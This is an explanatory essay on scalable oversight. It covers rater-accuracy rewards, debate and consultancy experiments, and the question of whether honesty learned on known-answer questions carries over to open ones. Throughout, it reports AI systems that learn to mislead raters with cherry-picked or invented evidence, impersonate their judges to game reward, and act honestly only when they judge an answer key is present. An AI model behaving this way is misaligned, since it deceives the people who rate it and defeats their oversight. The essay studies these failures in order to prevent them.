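# Does AI assistance trained on questions with known answers stay honest and useful on open questions?

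## What is the assistant rewarded for, and why does the reward need known answers?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on work the supervisor could not have done, or could not fully check, alone. The problem arises from how developers train language models. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers refine it by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a person or another model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The training therefore depends on the quality of the scores. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the difficulty as getting a reliable reward signal when human supervisors are scarce or less capable than the systems they supervise. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (OpenAI, 2022)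 gives examples. People struggle to spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, so a model trained on their judgement may learn to write things that look good but contain errors they keep missing.

One remedy is to give the rater, the person who judges the work, help from an AI assistant. A weaker AI model can also be the rater, and researchers then often call it a judge. Before the rater reaches a verdict, such as "option B" or "this solution is wrong", the assistant supplies arguments, evidence or criticism. This helps only if checking the assistant's input is easier than judging the work from scratch. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, state this as their key assumption and give the example of software, where verifying a bug is easier than finding one. They also had labellers look for flaws in summaries,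 some of which other people had written to contain a deliberate, hard-to-see flaw. Labellers who saw eight model-written critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labellers without them.

The model in that experiment learned to criticise by imitating critiques that people wrote. A more direct method is to reward the assistant based on how its help affects the verdict.

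### One round of training

The trainers pick a known-answer question, meaning one whose right answer they have recorded in an answer key. The rater does not see the key and cannot easily settle the question unaided, perhaps because the trainers have hidden a relevant passage or because the reasoning is too hard. The assistant writes its help, and the rater reads it and gives a verdict. A program compares the verdict with the key and computes a reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to give more of the kind of help that earned reward. This process repeats for many rounds with new questions. Because people are slow and expensive, the rater in most of these training runs is a frozen language model, meaning one that does not learn while the assistant does.

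With *v* for the verdict and *y* for the key, the rater-accuracy reward is

R = 1 if v = y, and R = 0 otherwise.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this reward in "B-convince", a side experiment at Google DeepMind reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a critic is rewarded for convincing a frozen judge of the correct verdict on it. The critic therefore has to defend the solution if it is right and refute it if it is wrong.

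A variant rewards the assistant only for improving the rater's verdict. The reward is the score of the assisted verdict minus the score of *v₀*, the verdict the rater would have given alone. It is +1 if the help turned a wrong verdict right, −1 if it turned a right one wrong, and 0 if it made no difference.

Suppose a rater faces 100 questions about a passage that only the assistant can read, each with two options. The rater gets 60 right alone, a little better than guessing, and 85 right with help. The plain reward averages 0.85 and the improvement reward averages 0.25. Because the improvement reward is a net figure, it can hide cases where the help made a right answer wrong. The help may have corrected 25 answers and spoiled none, or it may have corrected 30 of the 40 wrong answers and spoiled 5 of the 60 right ones.

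On any given question, good help earns exactly one point more than bad help under either reward, because the assistant can't influence what the rater would have said alone. Subtracting the baseline mainly makes the learning signal less noisy, since the assistant no longer gets credit for questions the rater would have got right without it. *MADA-RL* (2026) describes a similar subtraction in a setting without a rater, where a critic model's reward compares the critic's correctness with the average accuracy of the models whose answers it has read.

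If the trainers also cut off the negative values, the reward no longer penalizes help that makes answers worse. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) uses a reward close to this. A model explains which image is the preferred one, a frozen "listener" model reads the explanation, and one part of the reward is max(0, p − 0.5), where p is the probability the listener gives to the correct image. An explanation that lowers p to 0.1 gets the same zero on that part as one that leaves it at 0.5. In the example above, a rule with such a floor would give 0.30 to the assistant that corrects 30 verdicts and spoils 5, because the spoiled verdicts would not lower the reward. Harmful explanations are common enough for this to matter. *PrimeX* (2025) scores people's explanations of their opinions by how much they raise a language model's probability for those people's other answers,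 and the score is often negative.

### Paying for agreement instead

Trainers could drop the answer key and reward the assistant whenever the rater agrees with it or approves of its answer. This reward can be used on any question, including open questions, for which nobody has a key. But a wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one if it convinces the rater. Suppose the assistant argues for one option on each of the 100 questions, the rater accepts 95 of its answers, and 25 of those are wrong. The approval reward averages 0.95, while the rater-accuracy reward averages at most 0.75, even if the rater was right to reject the other five.

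*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects human raters. It distinguishes whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it as correct, and the automatic score that stands in for that person during training. The study trained small language models against such scores on two tasks, answering questions about a long story and writing short programs. Paid raters then had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten to judge each program. Across three set-ups, approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. When the score was fitted to human judgements of the story task, raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after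 training, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence.

The effect also appears with an AI judge and a much more capable model. Kenton and colleagues trained such a model on competition-style mathematics, rewarding it whenever a frozen, weaker AI judged its solution correct. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's own written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

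Those successes would have earned no reward under a rater-accuracy scheme, because the verdicts were wrong. This protection is the only reason to accept the need for known answers, but it is narrower than it may look. The reward depends only on the rater's final answer, not on how the rater reached it, so an invented quotation that steers the rater to the right option still earns full reward.

### Why not train on the answers directly?

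Someone who already has the answers seems to have no need for an assisted rater, because they could train a model directly on the answers. Kenton and colleagues make this point about their own mathematics problems, and their results support it. On problems held out from training, accuracy peaked at 77.3% for a model trained directly against the answer key, 72.6% with an AI judge in place of the key, and 74.7% when a critic attacked each solution before the judge voted.

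Questions with known answers are practice for the open questions the assistant is meant to help with. Trainee radiologists likewise read old scans whose biopsy results are on file, even though those patients don't need a diagnosis. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) applies this reasoning to debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, where nobody can measure whether it worked. The paper therefore recommends starting in domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not.

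An experimental design called sandwiching builds on the same idea. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses tasks on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts only grade the final result. The aim is to find a procedure that would work on the first attempt with nobody there to grade the result. In a first trial, participants answered 100 questions on each of two tasks, an exam-style test across many specialised subjects and a reading test that allowed five minutes for questions about a story of about 5,000 words. With an unreliable AI assistant to chat with, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

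Strict sandwiching keeps expert answers out of training, whereas the rater-accuracy reward uses them in every round. The two are compatible only if the trainers separate practice questions, whose answers they may use freely, from the questions they care about, whose answers (if any exist) they withhold until grading. For a truly open question, there will be no grading either. The approach then depends entirely on transfer, which means that what training produced on one kind of question persists when the assistant meets another kind.

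### What might transfer

People who ask whether assisted judging transfers may mean any of three things, and a good result on one is little evidence about the others.

The most literal thing that might carry over to open questions is the assistant's trained behaviour. Suppose training has taught a model to quote a hidden passage fairly and to concede a point when the passage contradicts it. Someone then asks the same model to help judge a research proposal. The model may or may not still concede points, because it was never rewarded for doing so on research proposals.

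Developers may also carry over only a choice of method, not a trained model. They compare several forms of help on known-answer questions, find the one that leaves raters most accurate, and use it for open questions with whatever model they have by then. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is mildly hopeful that knowledge about one approach will carry over in part to others. An experiment at Google DeepMind gives some reason for caution, because the ranking of methods changed as raters gained practice, even though the material stayed the same. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences with nine different displays of an AI fact-checker's work, or with none. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, only one display beat working alone by a statistically reliable margin. It showed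 search results with quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or conclusion, and raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. In a later round, when the raters were more practised, that advantage was gone, and a fuller display with the AI's reasoning, conclusions and stated confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help.

Raters also form habits of trust. Someone who has seen an assistant answer 85 of 100 questions correctly will expect similar accuracy on the next one, but its accuracy on open questions may be quite different. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to help human judges who know an AI system is usually but not always right. Jain and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, where wrong advice makes raters less accurate than they would be alone, from under-reliance, where raters reach the wrong verdict although the assistant had the right one. When their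 display showed the AI's reasoning and conclusions, raters were right 84% to 86% of the time on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided raters on sentences it had misjudged. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) warned that a substantial overall gain can hide this split. A frozen AI rater forms no new habits during training, but the assistant adapts to the ones it already has, and a person who takes over as rater on the open questions will have different habits.

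### "Honest" and "useful"

"Honest" and "useful" need definitions that still apply when a question has no known answer. Help is honest if it reports what the assistant believes, including its uncertainty, and omits nothing the assistant knows that would change the verdict. What the assistant "believes" can mean the probability it gives when someone asks it directly whether an answer contains a flaw, which implies nothing about a mind. Checking honesty then means comparing two outputs of the same model, its help and that probability, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

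Saunders and colleagues made roughly this comparison. They trained a single model both to judge whether a summary was flawed and to write a critique of it, and found that it was better at detecting that a summary was flawed than at identifying the flaw. They found no clear evidence that the gap shrinks in larger models. Part of the gap may arise because a model can detect a flaw without being able to describe it. Such an assistant can still be honest under the definition if it says that it doubts the summary but can't locate the fault. OpenAI stated the same goal for its assistants, that they should communicate every problem they "know about".

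Help is useful if the rater's verdict is better with it than without it. On questions with known answers, this can be measured by counting correct verdicts, like the 25 extra ones above. On an open question the verdict can still be better or worse, but nobody can score it at the time. A forecast can be scored once the outcome is known, and a conjecture may be proved years later. Questions of value are harder. For these, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests a standard that philosophers call reflective equilibrium, which is roughly the answer a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the relevant knowledge, and as long as they liked to think. The paper acknowledges that this idea behaves in subtle ways with real people, so "better" is less precise for questions of value than in mathematics.

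Help can be honest or useful without being both. An assistant that sincerely misreads the passage is honest but does harm, while the invented quotation that leads to the right option is useful but dishonest. The rater-accuracy reward encourages usefulness, and it encourages honesty only where dishonesty would lead to fewer correct verdicts. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure of its option and is right about as often as it expects to be. If it claims certainty and the rater always follows it, the verdict is right 70% of the time. If it admits to being 70% sure and the rater follows it on a random 70% of such questions, the verdict is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of the time. Training with that rater would teach the assistant to overstate its confidence. Admitting doubt is more useful to a rater who has some evidence of their own, because it tells them when to rely on that evidence.

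## How do questions with known answers differ from open ones?

Trainers get answer keys from several quite different sources. In each case the assistant has some advantage over the rater, and the kind of advantage affects how it can help.

### Where answer keys come from

Many experiments use reading tests in which the assistant sees a passage that the experimenters hide from the rater. The passages usually come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The answer key records the answer that each question's writer marked as correct. The rater may be just as good a reader as the assistant, but the assistant knows more because it has read the story. Experimenters can close this information gap by giving the rater the story, so they can also measure how well the rater would do after reading it.

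With solved mathematics problems, programming problems and logic puzzles, the rater sees all the same material as the assistant. The answer key is a recorded final answer, a set of tests that a program has to pass, or a pattern that the solution has to match exactly. The assistant reasons about the material better than the rater does, which creates a capability gap. The experimenters have no document that would close this gap, apart from the answer itself.

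Trainers can also plant errors in otherwise good work and record their locations in an answer key. The flawed summaries in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues had such a key, and PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, gets its wrong answers by altering correct ones. The assistant and the rater both see the altered work, so the gap between them is again in capability, or sometimes just in patience. The key covers only the planted errors, so if a supposedly sound text has a real flaw that nobody noticed, an assistant that points it out will lead the rater to a verdict that is scored as wrong.

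Some questions are too hard for the rater but not for specialists, such as the graduate-level science questions in a dataset called GPQA. The answer key records the specialists' answers. A good assistant's advantage over the rater comes from both facts the rater never learned and better reasoning about them. Sandwiching experiments rely on questions like these.

For forecasts that have since resolved, the answer key is what happened. Neither party knew the outcome when the forecast was made, so the assistant's only advantage is a better estimate. The outcome has to come after the assistant's training data ends, or the assistant may just remember it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, suggest using completed research in the same way, with results that came out after a model's knowledge ends. Answer keys of this kind are noisy, because events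 that a forecaster rightly gives a 70% chance will still fail to happen three times in ten.

### Kinds of open question

Open questions come in very different kinds. Some will be answered later, such as who will win next year's election or how a planned experiment will turn out. These differ from forecasting questions that have already been resolved only in when the answer becomes known.

Other questions have answers that nobody can yet establish. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ask whether an advanced AI system would act against its developers' intentions if it had a real chance to do serious harm. There is presumably an answer, but developers can't safely create that situation to find out. Instead, they measure stand-ins, such as behaviour in honesty tests, and have to judge how much these reveal.

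People can't always tell whether a question's accepted answer will hold up. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. The field gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to show how unreliable expert judgement can be. An answer key built from expert agreement in 1850 would have been wrong about the aether.

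On other questions, such as how a country should weigh growth against equality, competent people disagree about what would count as right. More evidence may narrow the disagreement without ending it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when a person can rely on an AI system's argument, and explicitly excludes statements that have no definite truth value.

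Even reading tests have a little of this problem. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when a test question is ambiguous, the rater has to guess what the question's writer meant, because the answer key is based on that reading. Outside the experiment, the right reading depends on who is asking and why. An adviser could then do harm by persuading the rater to accept a framing of the question that works against the rater's interests, and checking answers against a key would not reveal the harm.

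A controversial question can still have a known answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, had them judge disputed factual claims with AI help, and scored their verdicts against established facts. Both groups were more accurate after reading two-sided debates than after hearing from one adviser. The result is informative about raters who start with strong opinions, but it comes only from claims with known answers.

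### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Whether a question has an answer key is separate from how clear the standard of success is. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria, so someone can verify success and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

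Fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria, can still be easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though hardly anyone could write down exact rules for deciding. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement on it is also systematically flawed.

Systematic errors matter because adding more raters does not average them out. If 101 raters are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time. If they all share one misconception, the vote is as wrong as any single rater. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a safety assessment that rests on ten research papers. Ten independent results that agree would be strong evidence, but if all ten assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, they may all be wrong together, and a reviewer who reads every paper carefully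 can still be far too confident.

An unproved conjecture is open but crisp, because nobody knows the answer but mathematicians can check a proof if an assistant produces one. The photograph of a bus is fuzzy but has a good answer key. The hardest case for the rater-accuracy reward is a question that is open, fuzzy and hard to supervise, because there is no key to train on and no reliable way to recognise a good answer afterwards.

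### The selection effect

Questions enter an answer key because someone could settle them, and this filter can be strong. QuALITY's hard subset, for example, contains questions that most of five readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story, and that every reader with unlimited time got right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also required the readers with unlimited time to rate the answer as unambiguous. The remaining questions are hard to answer quickly but can be answered with enough time, whereas an open question may stay unsettled however long a reader spends on it.

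The filter is imperfect. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, people who had read the story rated the answer marked correct as arguable 10% of the time and as more or less wrong another 3%. From this, the team estimated that even a perfect procedure would agree with the answer key only about 92.5% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al.) surveyed existing tests of code and reasoning and rejected most of them because they were too easy for current models or had unreliable labels. This is sensible for an experiment, but it means the test questions have clearer answers than the questions people will eventually ask.

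Suppose a field has 1,000 questions, existing evidence settles 600 of them, and an assisted rater gets 85% of those right. If *a* is the rater's accuracy on the other 400, accuracy across the whole field is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4*a*, which could be anything from 51% to 91%. Testing more of the 600 makes the 85% estimate more precise but doesn't narrow that range. To narrow it, we need some reason to think that the settled and unsettled questions are alike in the ways that affect the rater's accuracy.

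Experimenters usually offer two answers to a known-answer question, one right and the other often the most tempting wrong answer. A rater who can refute one therefore knows the other is right. On an open question, the true answer may not be among the options, and refuting one proposal may leave many others possible.

An answer key also lets raters practise with feedback. Michael and colleagues told their raters the right answer after every session so that they could learn from their mistakes, but noted that people using a real system may not get such feedback.

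### Experiments with a hidden passage

To see whether one of these differences matters, researchers have tested whether help that works across an information gap also works across a capability gap. Most of the experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In standard consultancy, the experimenters assign the adviser's answer at random, so the adviser defends the wrong one half the time.

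Early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for the right and the wrong answer to QuALITY questions and to pick supporting snippets from the story. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer with the full story open, so they were limited by lack of time. On the roughly half of questions with the most carefully chosen wrong option, workers got 68.0% right with the story alone and 73.3% with the snippets added. When the arguments were added as well, accuracy was 71.7%, no better than with the snippets alone.

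*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) was a follow-up that let each side answer the other. Selected raters had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. Raters who saw only snippets were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also saw arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that the arguments helped.

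The results changed when raters could not see the story at all. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to debate as advisers and judge as raters. Raters saw only what the advisers wrote and the short excerpts the advisers chose to reveal, which the software certified as genuine. Khan and colleagues used a similar set-up with AI advisers and both human and AI raters.

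| Experiment | Advisers | Raters | Rater alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | about 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | about 50% (chance) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 showed no debate advantage in 2023, seemingly because it argued poorly. It quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. When it argued alone for the wrong answer, it fooled raters 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human advisers in the same position. In about half of the mistakes that raters made with a lone human adviser, the adviser was hiding the decisive evidence and the rater failed to draw it out. In a debate,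 an opponent who has read the same story can supply that evidence.

Models argued better by 2024, when Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made raters more accurate, but more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, though the models had already been trained to favour honesty, and Khan and colleagues caution that a deceptive model might behave differently.

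### What a quotation can settle

A quotation is more decisive in a reading test than almost any evidence is elsewhere. Khan and colleagues used a program that marked a quotation as verified only if its words matched the story, and they told raters to trust nothing else. Without this tool, accuracy fell because an adviser defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Raters did best when they saw quotations without arguments, which fits what Parrish and colleagues found, that snippets helped but arguments didn't.

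Zhang and colleagues argue that a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI system responds. Suppose someone claims that a conference schedule meets all 20 of its requirements, and a reviewer checks one at random. If the schedule breaks a requirement, the check has at least a 1/20 chance of catching it. More generally, if a true claim always passes a check and a false claim passes with probability *q*, passing multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1/*q*. With a single broken requirement, *q* is 19/20, so one passed check raises the odds by only about 5%. For the claim that certain words appear in a story, *q* is practically zero because the program rejects invented quotations.

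The rater still has to infer the answer from the words, and a genuine quotation can mislead. But the story is finite, both debaters have read all of it, and because it is fiction, nothing outside it bears on the question. One debate in the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues was about whether an alien ship was taking its human captives to its masters or to bounty hunters. One argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that, but if it were false, the opponent could refute it by quoting a single line that mentions them.

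These conditions seldom hold on an open question. A program can confirm that a sentence appears in a published article, but this doesn't show that the article is right, and nobody knows *q* for that claim. The relevant evidence may be spread over thousands of articles that neither side has read, or may not exist yet, so an opponent's silence is much weaker evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on verifiable evidence, and they leave open whether debate would work if the advisers had to draw on a whole scientific literature.

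### When the rater sees everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two gaps. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to debate or advise on 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and used four AI models of varying strength as judges. They hid an article from the judge in three tasks and hid nothing in the others, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge. GPQA appeared in both groups, once with a hidden article that explained the answer and once with no article.

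When the article was hidden from the judge, debate beat both consultancy and the judge's unaided answer for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But every judge did better still when it read the article itself. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy but was barely better than no help. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

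Part of this contrast is about room to improve. A judge who can't see the article starts near chance, and any true information helps. Khan and colleagues allow for this with a measure called performance gap recovered:

(accuracy with help − accuracy alone) ÷ (accuracy with the story − accuracy alone).

Debate recovered about 60% of the gap in the experiment. A capability gap has no comparable ceiling, because no document would make a weak mathematician strong. The size of the drop between the two kinds of task is therefore hard to interpret, although for some judges the benefit disappeared altogether.

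Kenton and colleagues also had the adviser defend the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to ordinary use. A lone adviser convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice and somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied the capability gap again, with newer models and a different format. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. The same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. Neither role requires the model to argue for an answer it would reject, so a proposer without a critic isn't handicapped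 as the adviser is in standard consultancy. The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

Elasky and his co-authors scored judges by macro-F1, which penalizes a judge that calls everything correct. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines the fraction of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right with the fraction of solutions deserving that verdict that received it. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of about 41%.

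Debate helped in three of the five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge. On the grid puzzles, the gain over the lone adviser was 14.0 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash and 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. On programming, Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B gained 14.0 points, or 7.3 under a simpler prompt. The differences for the other two programming pairings were +1.4 points for gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B and −0.2 for Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3-4B, neither distinguishable from zero.

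The successful and unsuccessful pairings differed in whether the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and in whether the judge checked the critic's claims. In the three successful pairings, judges worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases with a lone adviser, but in only 16% to 31% once a critic had spoken, and it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of resolving it. The size of the gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the split. On programming, the larger model in the successful Qwen pairing solved 73.7% of problems alone and its judge 65.2%, a gap of 8.5 points. In the unsuccessful gpt-oss pairing, the figures were 67.7% and 59.0%, a gap of 8.7. With only five pairings, the explanation based on critics' accuracy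 and judges' checking is a well-supported hypothesis at best, and the researchers say they can't fully separate it from general differences in ability.

Both studies found that debate can beat a lone adviser when nothing is hidden, so these results contradict the 2024 ones less than they may seem to. In the newer experiment, a useful critic helped by giving the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails or a grid that the proposed rule gets wrong. This helps with a capability gap in roughly the way a verified quotation helps with an information gap. The type of gap may therefore matter less than whether the help contains something the rater can test, which is a problem for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Elasky and his co-authors suggest that a critic might expose a hidden causal assumption in a research proposal, but they did not test this. They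 advise measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge before relying on debate, but nobody can measure this directly on an open question, because scoring the critic requires an answer key.

### Prompted help and trained help

The experiments above tested help from people or from models that followed a prompt, and none trained an AI adviser on raters' verdicts. The closest they came to training was selecting persuasive drafts. This improved raters' accuracy in the reading experiment by Khan and colleagues, but a milder version, which picked the best of four drafts, made no clear difference across the nine tasks in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. Training can push a model much further towards whatever wins raters over, including tactics that no prompt would bring out.

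*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is an exception. It compared models trained to win debates with models trained as lone advisers. In one test, raters read a single statement for each side, so the two conditions looked identical to them. Raters were still more accurate with the models trained for debate, so the training itself affected how useful the arguments were.

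## Why might honesty learned on known answers hold, or fail, on open questions?

A rater-accuracy reward depends only on what the assistant does on its training questions. Several policies (rules that determine what the assistant outputs for a given question) can earn almost the same reward on those questions but give very different help on open ones. Adding more known-answer questions of the same sort doesn't show which policy the assistant has learned, because all of these policies do well on them too.

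### Three policies that earn almost the same reward

For example, an assistant might help a rater decide whether computer programs work. The trainers have tested every program in the training set, so they know which ones work. Under an honest policy, the assistant tells the rater what it believes about each program, including where it notices a fault and whether it is unsure.

A key-guessing assistant works out what the people who wrote the answer key would have recorded and argues for that. On the training programs, it nearly always gives the same answer as an honest assistant, because the key is nearly always right. But if a program has a fault that those people would have missed, the honest assistant reports it, while the key-guessing assistant argues that the program works.

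Under a split policy, the assistant helps honestly when a question looks like one that someone already has the answer to, and otherwise says whatever the rater will find plausible.

The split policy loses little reward in training. Suppose the most plausible answer is wrong on 30% of questions, and the assistant mistakes 5% of known-answer questions for open ones. Out of 1,000 training questions, it treats 50 as open and argues for the most plausible answer, which is wrong on 15 of them. An honest assistant might also have got some of those 15 wrong, and the rater might see through some of the bad arguments, so the loss is at most 15 verdicts in 1,000, or 1.5 percentage points of reward. If raters are right 85% of the time, chance alone gives the average reward on a random batch of 1,000 questions a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. On open questions, the same assistant argues for a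 wrong answer 30% of the time.

In general, the assistant loses at most *m* × *w* in reward, where *m* is the share of known-answer questions that it mistakes for open ones and *w* is the share on which the plausible answer is wrong. Reinforcement learning can act on small differences if it runs long enough, but the assistant can recover this reward by becoming honest everywhere or by getting better at recognising known-answer questions. If *w* is 30%, reducing *m* from 5% to 1% lowers the maximum loss from 1.5 points to 0.3 without changing the assistant's behaviour on open questions.

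This calculation only shows that the reward would be slow to remove a split policy. It doesn't explain why an assistant would acquire one, since being honest on every question earns at least as much reward. The most likely reason is that developers also train assistants on people's ratings, which reward plausible answers wherever the raters can't check them. An assistant trained with both kinds of reward would do best overall by giving accurate answers when there is an answer key and plausible ones otherwise.

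The key-guessing policy can earn more reward than honesty. If the key is more or less wrong on 3% of questions, as in the reading test that Michael and colleagues used, an honest assistant loses up to 3 points of reward, while an assistant that can predict the key's mistakes loses none. With these numbers, training pushes towards key-guessing about twice as hard as it pushes against the split policy.

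### How much can be proved?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their model, an AI system answers questions directly, with no rater in between, and an evaluator scores the answers. They call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. They first show that if a system is capable enough and has enough information, its best guesses are always right, so rewarding truthful answers also rewards honest ones.

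The difficulty comes with questions outside the training set. In one of their examples, a model learns to predict whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either correctness or what the engineer would say. The two predictions would differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. They call a system that gives the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator, which corresponds to the key-guessing policy.

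They then prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every system that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator, because an honest system would lose reward wherever the evaluator is wrong. They also prove that if the evaluator is perfect during training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the training method doesn't favor one system over another that performs equally well.

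Despite the word "impossibility", the second result only rules out a guarantee and doesn't show how often training goes wrong. The same reasoning applies to any learned skill. A model that has learned to add six-digit numbers could in principle do anything with seven-digit ones, whatever its score on six-digit sums. In practice, though, a learning algorithm usually reaches some policies more easily than others that earn equal reward, a tendency known as inductive bias. Whether that bias favours honesty is an empirical question that this kind of theorem can't answer.

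Pessimists can answer that strange behaviour on seven-digit sums is contrived, whereas a model could naturally learn to predict what an evaluator will say. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, compared learning to answer honestly with learning to predict a person's answers. He imagined a model that learns both to make money and to answer questions about the world, with training answers only for questions that people can answer reliably. If an honest model bought a stock because it expected a merger, it would tell its users about the merger when they asked. Honesty might be easy to learn if there is a simple way to put the model's picture of the world into words. But a model that trades stocks already has to predict people, and it could reuse that ability to predict how a person would answer.

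### Direct translators and human simulators

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examined this contrast using an imaginary vault, where an AI system protects a diamond by choosing among plans too complicated for people to follow. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show if the system carries out a plan. Another part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal workings and answers people's questions about what is really happening.

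Suppose a robber will take the diamond and make the camera show an old picture of it. To forecast the footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form. A reporter that is a direct translator converts this representation into human terms and answers that the diamond is gone. A reporter that is a human simulator uses only the forecast footage to work out what a person watching it would conclude, and answers that the diamond is safe. If the trainers use only scenes that people can understand fully, both reporters give the same answers and get the same score.

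One remedy is to label the scenes with information that the person watching doesn't have. The rater-accuracy reward does this whenever its answer key contains information hidden from the rater. In the vault example, a trusted person operates the controls, tries to fool an observer, and records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the wrong answer, so training would reject it.

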